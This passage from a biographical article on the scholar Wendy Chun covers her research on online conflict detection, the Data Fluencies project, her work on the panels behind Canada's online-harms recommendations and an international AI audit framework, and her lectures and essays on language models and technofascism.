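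It is less clear how good any of these scores are, because the researchers do not specify whether their scores for BERT measure how well it spots conflict or the absence of conflict. The best logistic regression score was 38.30. In the 716 test conversations, one version of logistic regression found all 602 with conflict but recognised only 27 of the 114 without it, which gives an F1 score of 38.3 for spotting the absence of conflict and about 93 for spotting conflict. If the BERT scores are for the absence of conflict, BERT is far better than logistic regression. If they are for conflict, a program that answered "conflict" every time would score about 91, and every version of BERT without the topic words scores below that.

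Telling agonism from antagonism was harder still, and the paper has only a first attempt. The researchers took a program's estimates, from 0 to 1, of a conversation's toxicity (T), constructiveness (S) and conflict (C), and measured how far it was from an ideal of no toxicity and full constructiveness and conflict:

Agonism score = 1 − √(T² + (1 − S)² + (1 − C)²)

A heated but thoughtful argument with T = 0.1, S = 0.8 and C = 0.9 would score about 0.76. If toxicity rose to 0.9 and constructiveness fell to 0.2, the score would drop to about −0.21. A second formula scored unproductive conflict in the same way. New readers then judged conversations from the top of both rankings. Of the conversations they called agonistic, 76.5 per cent came from the top 100 for agonism. Of those they called antagonistic, 80 per cent came from the top 100 for unproductive conflict. These were extreme cases, though,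 and most arguments a moderator has to judge will be less clear. Agreement among the readers was moderate (κ = 0.44).

Canute and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose subjects likely to cause conflict, used one platform and one language, and knew nothing about the demographics of the people arguing. They warn that an employer could use such a detector to suppress talk of forming a union. For the original project, the largest gap is that they never tested a reply, so their work doesn't show which counterspeech would calm the conflicts their models detect. Their data and code are public, and they planned an online demonstration of the models.

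### The Data Fluencies Project

The institute's largest grant came in 2022, when the Mellon Foundation, an American funder of the arts and humanities, gave it C$6.22 million (a little under US$5 million at the time) for three years. *SFU Digital Democracies Institute receives $6.22 million funding* (Mann, 2022) does not specify the currency. Mann was Chun's research assistant, as The Peak disclosed, but did not work on the project.

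Chun uses "data fluency" to mean the ability to question, reshape and resist data systems, which she considers a step beyond data literacy. For example, a data-literate person can find the neighbourhood with the most arrests on a crime map, while someone with data fluency might also ask where the police were patrolling and then help residents make a different map.

The project had four parts: research on how disinformation shuts people out, tests of whether machine learning programs solve the problems they are meant to solve, work on whose voices count online, and teaching. The Social Science Research Council's *Data Fluencies* lists the partners as York University in Canada, the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and Emerson College and the universities of Kentucky and Southern California in the United States. The University of Kentucky received US$501,393 of the money for work between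 July 2022 and August 2024.

Some of the money paid for researchers' time. The Digital Democracies Institute (2023) announced semester-long fellowships for two SFU professors, Susan Erikson in health sciences and Victoria Thomas in communication. Five doctoral students received grants the following year, according to the Social Science Research Council's *2024 Data Fluencies Dissertation Grantees Announced* (2024).

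The public side is harder to assess because the announcements show who received support, but not what members of the public learned. Chun's team planned exhibitions, performances and a free night school in Vancouver, where the SFU professor Gillian Russell would help people imagine better technologies. The night school had not yet started when the Canada 150 Research Chairs Program described it, at least two years into the grant.

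Chun's emphasis had shifted by then. In 2018 she was proposing algorithms for counterspeech, but in 2022 she told Mann that the internet was a "trash fire" partly because people had looked for technical solutions to political and social problems. She has not given up on building things, and the Mellon project included plans for new language software for communities that developers usually ignore. But the project's best-documented work is fellowships and grants, and its aims don't depend on anyone building a better recommender.

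### A second federal chair

Chun continues in the same direction in her new post, the Tier 1 Canada Research Chair in Critical Algorithmic Studies. It was one of 165 new and renewed chairs, worth nearly $140 million in total, that the government announced on 13 May 2026. Her programme is called Data Fluencies for Multivocal Futures, where "multivocal" means making room for many voices. SFU News said the programme is needed because many widely used AI systems draw on public data and resources but concentrate power in a few organisations.

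Under the new programme, Chun intends to develop humanities-led AI projects with computer scientists, social scientists and artists, and to try new forms of public dialogue. She and her colleagues were already studying AI's effects on work, prisons and education. SFU's announcement gives no start date for the chair, but a seven-year term beginning in 2026 would last until 2033.

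## Policy panels, public statements on AI, and honours

Chun has served on three advisory panels on what governments and companies should do about digital systems. She was a member of two Canadian panels and chaired an international one on AI audits. Her own views on AI are clearer in the lectures and the essay she produced between 2024 and 2026.

### Two Canadian panels

The Public Policy Forum, an Ottawa think tank, set up the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression in 2020 to find ways to reduce online harm while protecting free speech. In their first report, in January 2021, the commissioners recommended a legal duty for platforms to act responsibly, a regulator to enforce it and a quick way to remove posts that put someone in imminent danger. The government included a duty of the same name in the online harms bill it introduced in February 2024, but the bill died when the parliamentary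 session ended in January 2025.

In 2023, Simon Fraser University described Chun as a former commissioner but did not give the dates of her term, so she may not have worked on the 2021 report. The duty also addresses a different problem from the one in her books, since a platform could promptly remove every dangerous post and still sort its users by similarity.

Chun was also on an expert panel on AI for science and engineering, according to the Council of Canadian Academies (2021), a non-profit that assesses evidence for policymakers. The National Research Council of Canada and several research funders had asked what legal, ethical, social and policy problems would arise as scientists used AI to design studies and make discoveries. The panel published its report, *Leaps and Boundaries*, in 2022. The report makes no policy recommendations because the council's panels only assess evidence.

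### What an AI audit examines

Chun chaired the panel on global standards for AI audits at the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation in Zurich. These audits are structured examinations of an AI system's risks, effects or compliance with rules. The panel's 16 members came from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. According to IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025), their task was to establish a scientific consensus on what makes an audit effective and trustworthy.

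The panel responded to a United Nations advisory body in IPIE's *AI Audits Key to Governance* (2024). It observed that governments generally audit for legal compliance, businesses for risks they need to reduce, and civil society groups for good or harm to society. There was no agreement on what to audit, who should do it or at what stage of a system's life. The UN body's interim report on governing AI had not mentioned audits.

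If a hiring program selects 30 per cent of male applicants for interview and 21 per cent of female applicants, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's. American regulators treat anything under 80 per cent as a rough warning sign of discrimination. An auditor could calculate this from a spreadsheet, and a compliance audit might end there. Chun's panel wanted auditors also to examine whether a system delivers the benefits its maker promised and how it affects workers, communities and the environment. For the hiring program, that could mean asking whether it finds better employees and how much the people who labelled its training data earned.

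The panel's literature review drew on 78 articles, 21 documents from industry associations and standards bodies, and policies from 20 countries, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Global Approaches to Auditing Artificial Intelligence*. The panel concluded that a trustworthy system needs internal, external and community auditors (IPIE, 2024). Internal auditors usually get the most access, but the company may keep their results private. External auditors, such as academics, can earn more public trust, but developers often give them less access. Community auditors are people the system affects.

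In the hiring example, an internal auditor could inspect the code. An academic could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and rejected applicants could pool their results and look for a pattern. The panel also asked for "safe harbor" protections for academics and journalists who conduct independent audits. Without these protections, the company could threaten to sue the academic for breaking its terms of use.

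### The missing standards

After nine months of deliberation, the panel announced its framework in December 2024. IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four main features:

- Auditors must be independent and qualified to assess social and environmental risks as well as technical ones.
- They must have full access to models, data and information about risks.
- They must take account of effects around the world, especially in the Global South.
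- Their findings must be public, so that affected communities have a say in what happens next.

The panel found no universally accepted standards for AI audits. Existing audits rarely involved independent auditors or provided enough evidence, according to IPIE's *Recommendations for a Global AI Auditing Framework* (2024). Most took place in North America and Europe and looked for effects there. The panel also identified two neglected subjects, insecure work and Indigenous data sovereignty (the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves), in a passage of the full report quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025). It proposed common protocols that national and local auditors could adapt, rather than identical audits everywhere.

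The hardest proposal to carry out is that audits should cover the entire supply chain, from mining rare-earth minerals to developing models. An auditor of the hiring program would have to trace the minerals in chips owned by a cloud company the employer may never have dealt with. Several auditors could divide the work, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh a good result on bias against a bad one on mining.

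A separate proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), focuses more narrowly on the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. It also calls for independent auditors, but would let companies publish summarised or redacted reports while boards, executives and some regulators see the full ones. Redaction can keep useful information from attackers, but it also gives affected communities less to act on. The proposal calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Chun's panel also wanted auditors to be independent, and it is hard to see how they could be without some such arrangement.

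*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues for a standing body to set audit standards, as other fields have. AI changes quickly, and auditors who keep using an old checklist could end up "safety washing", making a product look safe without making it safer. Chun's panel set out a framework for what a good audit needs, but someone also has to keep that framework up to date.

IPIE took the recommendations to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In *World Leaders Must Deliver on Global Transparency Standards at Paris AI Summit* (2025), IPIE's president, Philip Howard, called for global, independent audits, and IPIE announced a new panel on AI and economic inclusion led by the sociologist Jen Schradie. IPIE thus continued to raise the subject with governments, but the framework has no force until a government requires such audits or a company agrees to open its records.

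Chun's own comment on the framework was more critical than the joint findings. She said that current audits do not capture the effects of AI systems or show whether "their promises translate into real benefits", and pointed out that society had not let oil and tobacco companies audit only themselves. She used the phrase "catastrophic consequences" for the Gulf oil spill and smoking, not for AI.

Her comparison is a good argument for outside checks, but it gives little guidance on what to check. Inspectors can measure oil in seawater, while people disagree about what makes a hiring program fair. Chun's objection to testing programs against past records also applies when auditors do the testing.

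### Language models and critical theory

Since late 2024 Chun has given several versions of a lecture called "Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory". Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of writing. In her abstract for the Pioneer Centre for AI (2025) in Copenhagen, where she spoke that June, she described the usual formula of "ethical AI" as "increasingly bankrupt".

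In *Humanities and AI* (2025), the abstract for an October lecture at Virginia Commonwealth University, Chun argued that people who want to add the humanities to AI to make it ethical assume that the humanities are already ethical. In her view, this reduces the humanities to Mill, Kant, Bentham and Aristotle, and erases recent work that has challenged the humanities themselves to be more ethical. She added that it can also let technology companies hand off their responsibility to others.

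Chun prefers to start from ideas that critical theory and language processing share, such as the notion that value comes from difference. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure made the classic case for it in the early twentieth century. French *mouton* can mean the animal or its meat. English "sheep" has a different value because English also has "mutton" for the meat.

Engineers reached something similar by counting which words appear near each other. In a toy version with two contexts, "sheep" might appear eight times near "graze" and once near "roast", and "mutton" once near "graze" and eight times near "roast". Those counts put the words at (8, 1) and (1, 8). Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of the two lines from zero:

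(8 × 1 + 1 × 8) / (√65 × √65) = 16/65 ≈ 0.25

If *mouton* appeared nine times near the French equivalent of each context, it would be at (9, 9), with a similarity of about 0.79 to both English words. Language models use far more coordinates and learn them by prediction instead of counting, but a word's position still matters only in relation to other words.

Chun's other example is the mapping of "latent and manifest spaces". Freud called the thoughts behind a dream latent and the dream a person remembers manifest, and engineers call a model's internal coordinates a latent space. Chun says such parallels are why the insights of generative AI give critical theorists a sense of déjà vu.

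In 2025 Chun promised that the parallels would help explain the models' limitations. Her claims were more ambitious by July 2026, when she spoke in Lüneburg, Germany. In Leuphana University's *Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory* (2026), she describes language models as "a posthuman writing technology" and says the humanities and social sciences are important for understanding how and why they work. She also wants scholars and engineers to build more creative models together. *Large Language Models in Focus* (2026), the university's short report on the lecture, adds that she sees these fields as fundamental to understanding the models' success.

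An engineer could answer that two things described in the same words don't necessarily work the same way, which is close to what Chun herself told theorists of control in 2006. In Freud's theory, the mind disguises latent thoughts because they are unacceptable, but nothing is disguised in a model's latent space. Many current models also learn from rewards for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems, which a theory of how words get their value doesn't cover. Engineers would find Chun's approach more persuasive if it predicted something they would otherwise miss, such as a kind of mistake that a new model will make.

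### Cruelty and technofascism

Chun's writing on politics has become darker. In "Our Cruel Crude Techne?", an essay published on the blog of the journal *Critical Inquiry* on 13 May 2025, she begins by saying that the present seems marked by cruelty. Her examples include online trolls and best-selling books that warn Christians against "toxic empathy" towards immigrant families. "To put it most provocatively," she writes, "we've moved from a moment of masochism to one of sadism."

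Chun is claiming that something has changed, but online cruelty is not new. She was already planning a project on abusive language in 2018. The books support her claim better than the trolls do, because their authors openly defend a lack of sympathy as a principle. But a few best-sellers can't show that people in general have become crueller.

On 12 September 2025 she gave a keynote at the Haus der Kulturen der Welt (HKW), an arts centre in Berlin, on technology's role in the return of fascism. In the abstract, HKW's *Technofascism* (2025), she lists social media algorithms "designed to create agitated clusters of comforting rage", dreams of replacing almost all workers with AI, and open calls to destroy democratic systems. She thinks the new element is that, instead of building mass movements, the people she describes want to separate themselves and flee a dying planet in the name of freedom.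 She also says that machine learning "trains" its users, but leaves open how far technology drives fascism.

The word "designed" raises the same difficulty as calling polarization a goal. The emphasis on escape is also a reason to doubt the fascism label. The historian Robert Paxton's definition of fascism includes a mass-based party of nationalist militants, and people who plan to leave everyone else behind have little need for such a party.

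Cosmin Costinas, who curated the *Global Fascisms* exhibition at HKW, raised a related doubt in an essay for it, asking whether it is helpful to connect fascists, who exalted war, with politicians who campaign on peace. He answers by treating fascism as a set of symptoms of different crises. That view can accommodate Chun's case, but the more forms fascism can take, the less useful the name is for predicting what its followers will do next.

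Chun stresses discrimination more consistently than any other AI harm. "Discrimination and injustice do not simply come from outside the machine," she told Simon Fraser University in 2023, because cultural and social prejudices are embedded in technical defaults. She added that the outlines of a solution can also emerge from inside the machine. She has long been concerned about disinformation too, and in her recent lectures she gives more attention to the replacement of workers and to companies that avoid responsibility.

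### Fellowships and academies

Leuphana University's biography of Chun lists five fellowships, without dates. Three are from institutions that give scholars time and space for their own projects: the Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study at Harvard, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the American Academy in Berlin. The other two are from the Guggenheim Foundation and the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which mainly provide money and choose people for their past work and the promise of their proposals. The Council of Canadian Academies listed all but the Princeton fellowship in its May 2021 profile of Chun, so she had held those four by then.

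The Royal Society of Canada elected Chun to its Academy of the Arts and Humanities in 2022. Simon Fraser University said the honour focused on her contributions to research in Canada, where she had worked for about four years. In 2023 the British Academy made her an international fellow, a distinction for scholars of high international standing nominated by their peers. The university said this honour recognised her international projects and eight books, a total that must include books she edited or co-wrote.

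Leuphana's July 2026 biography lists no later fellowship or academy election.
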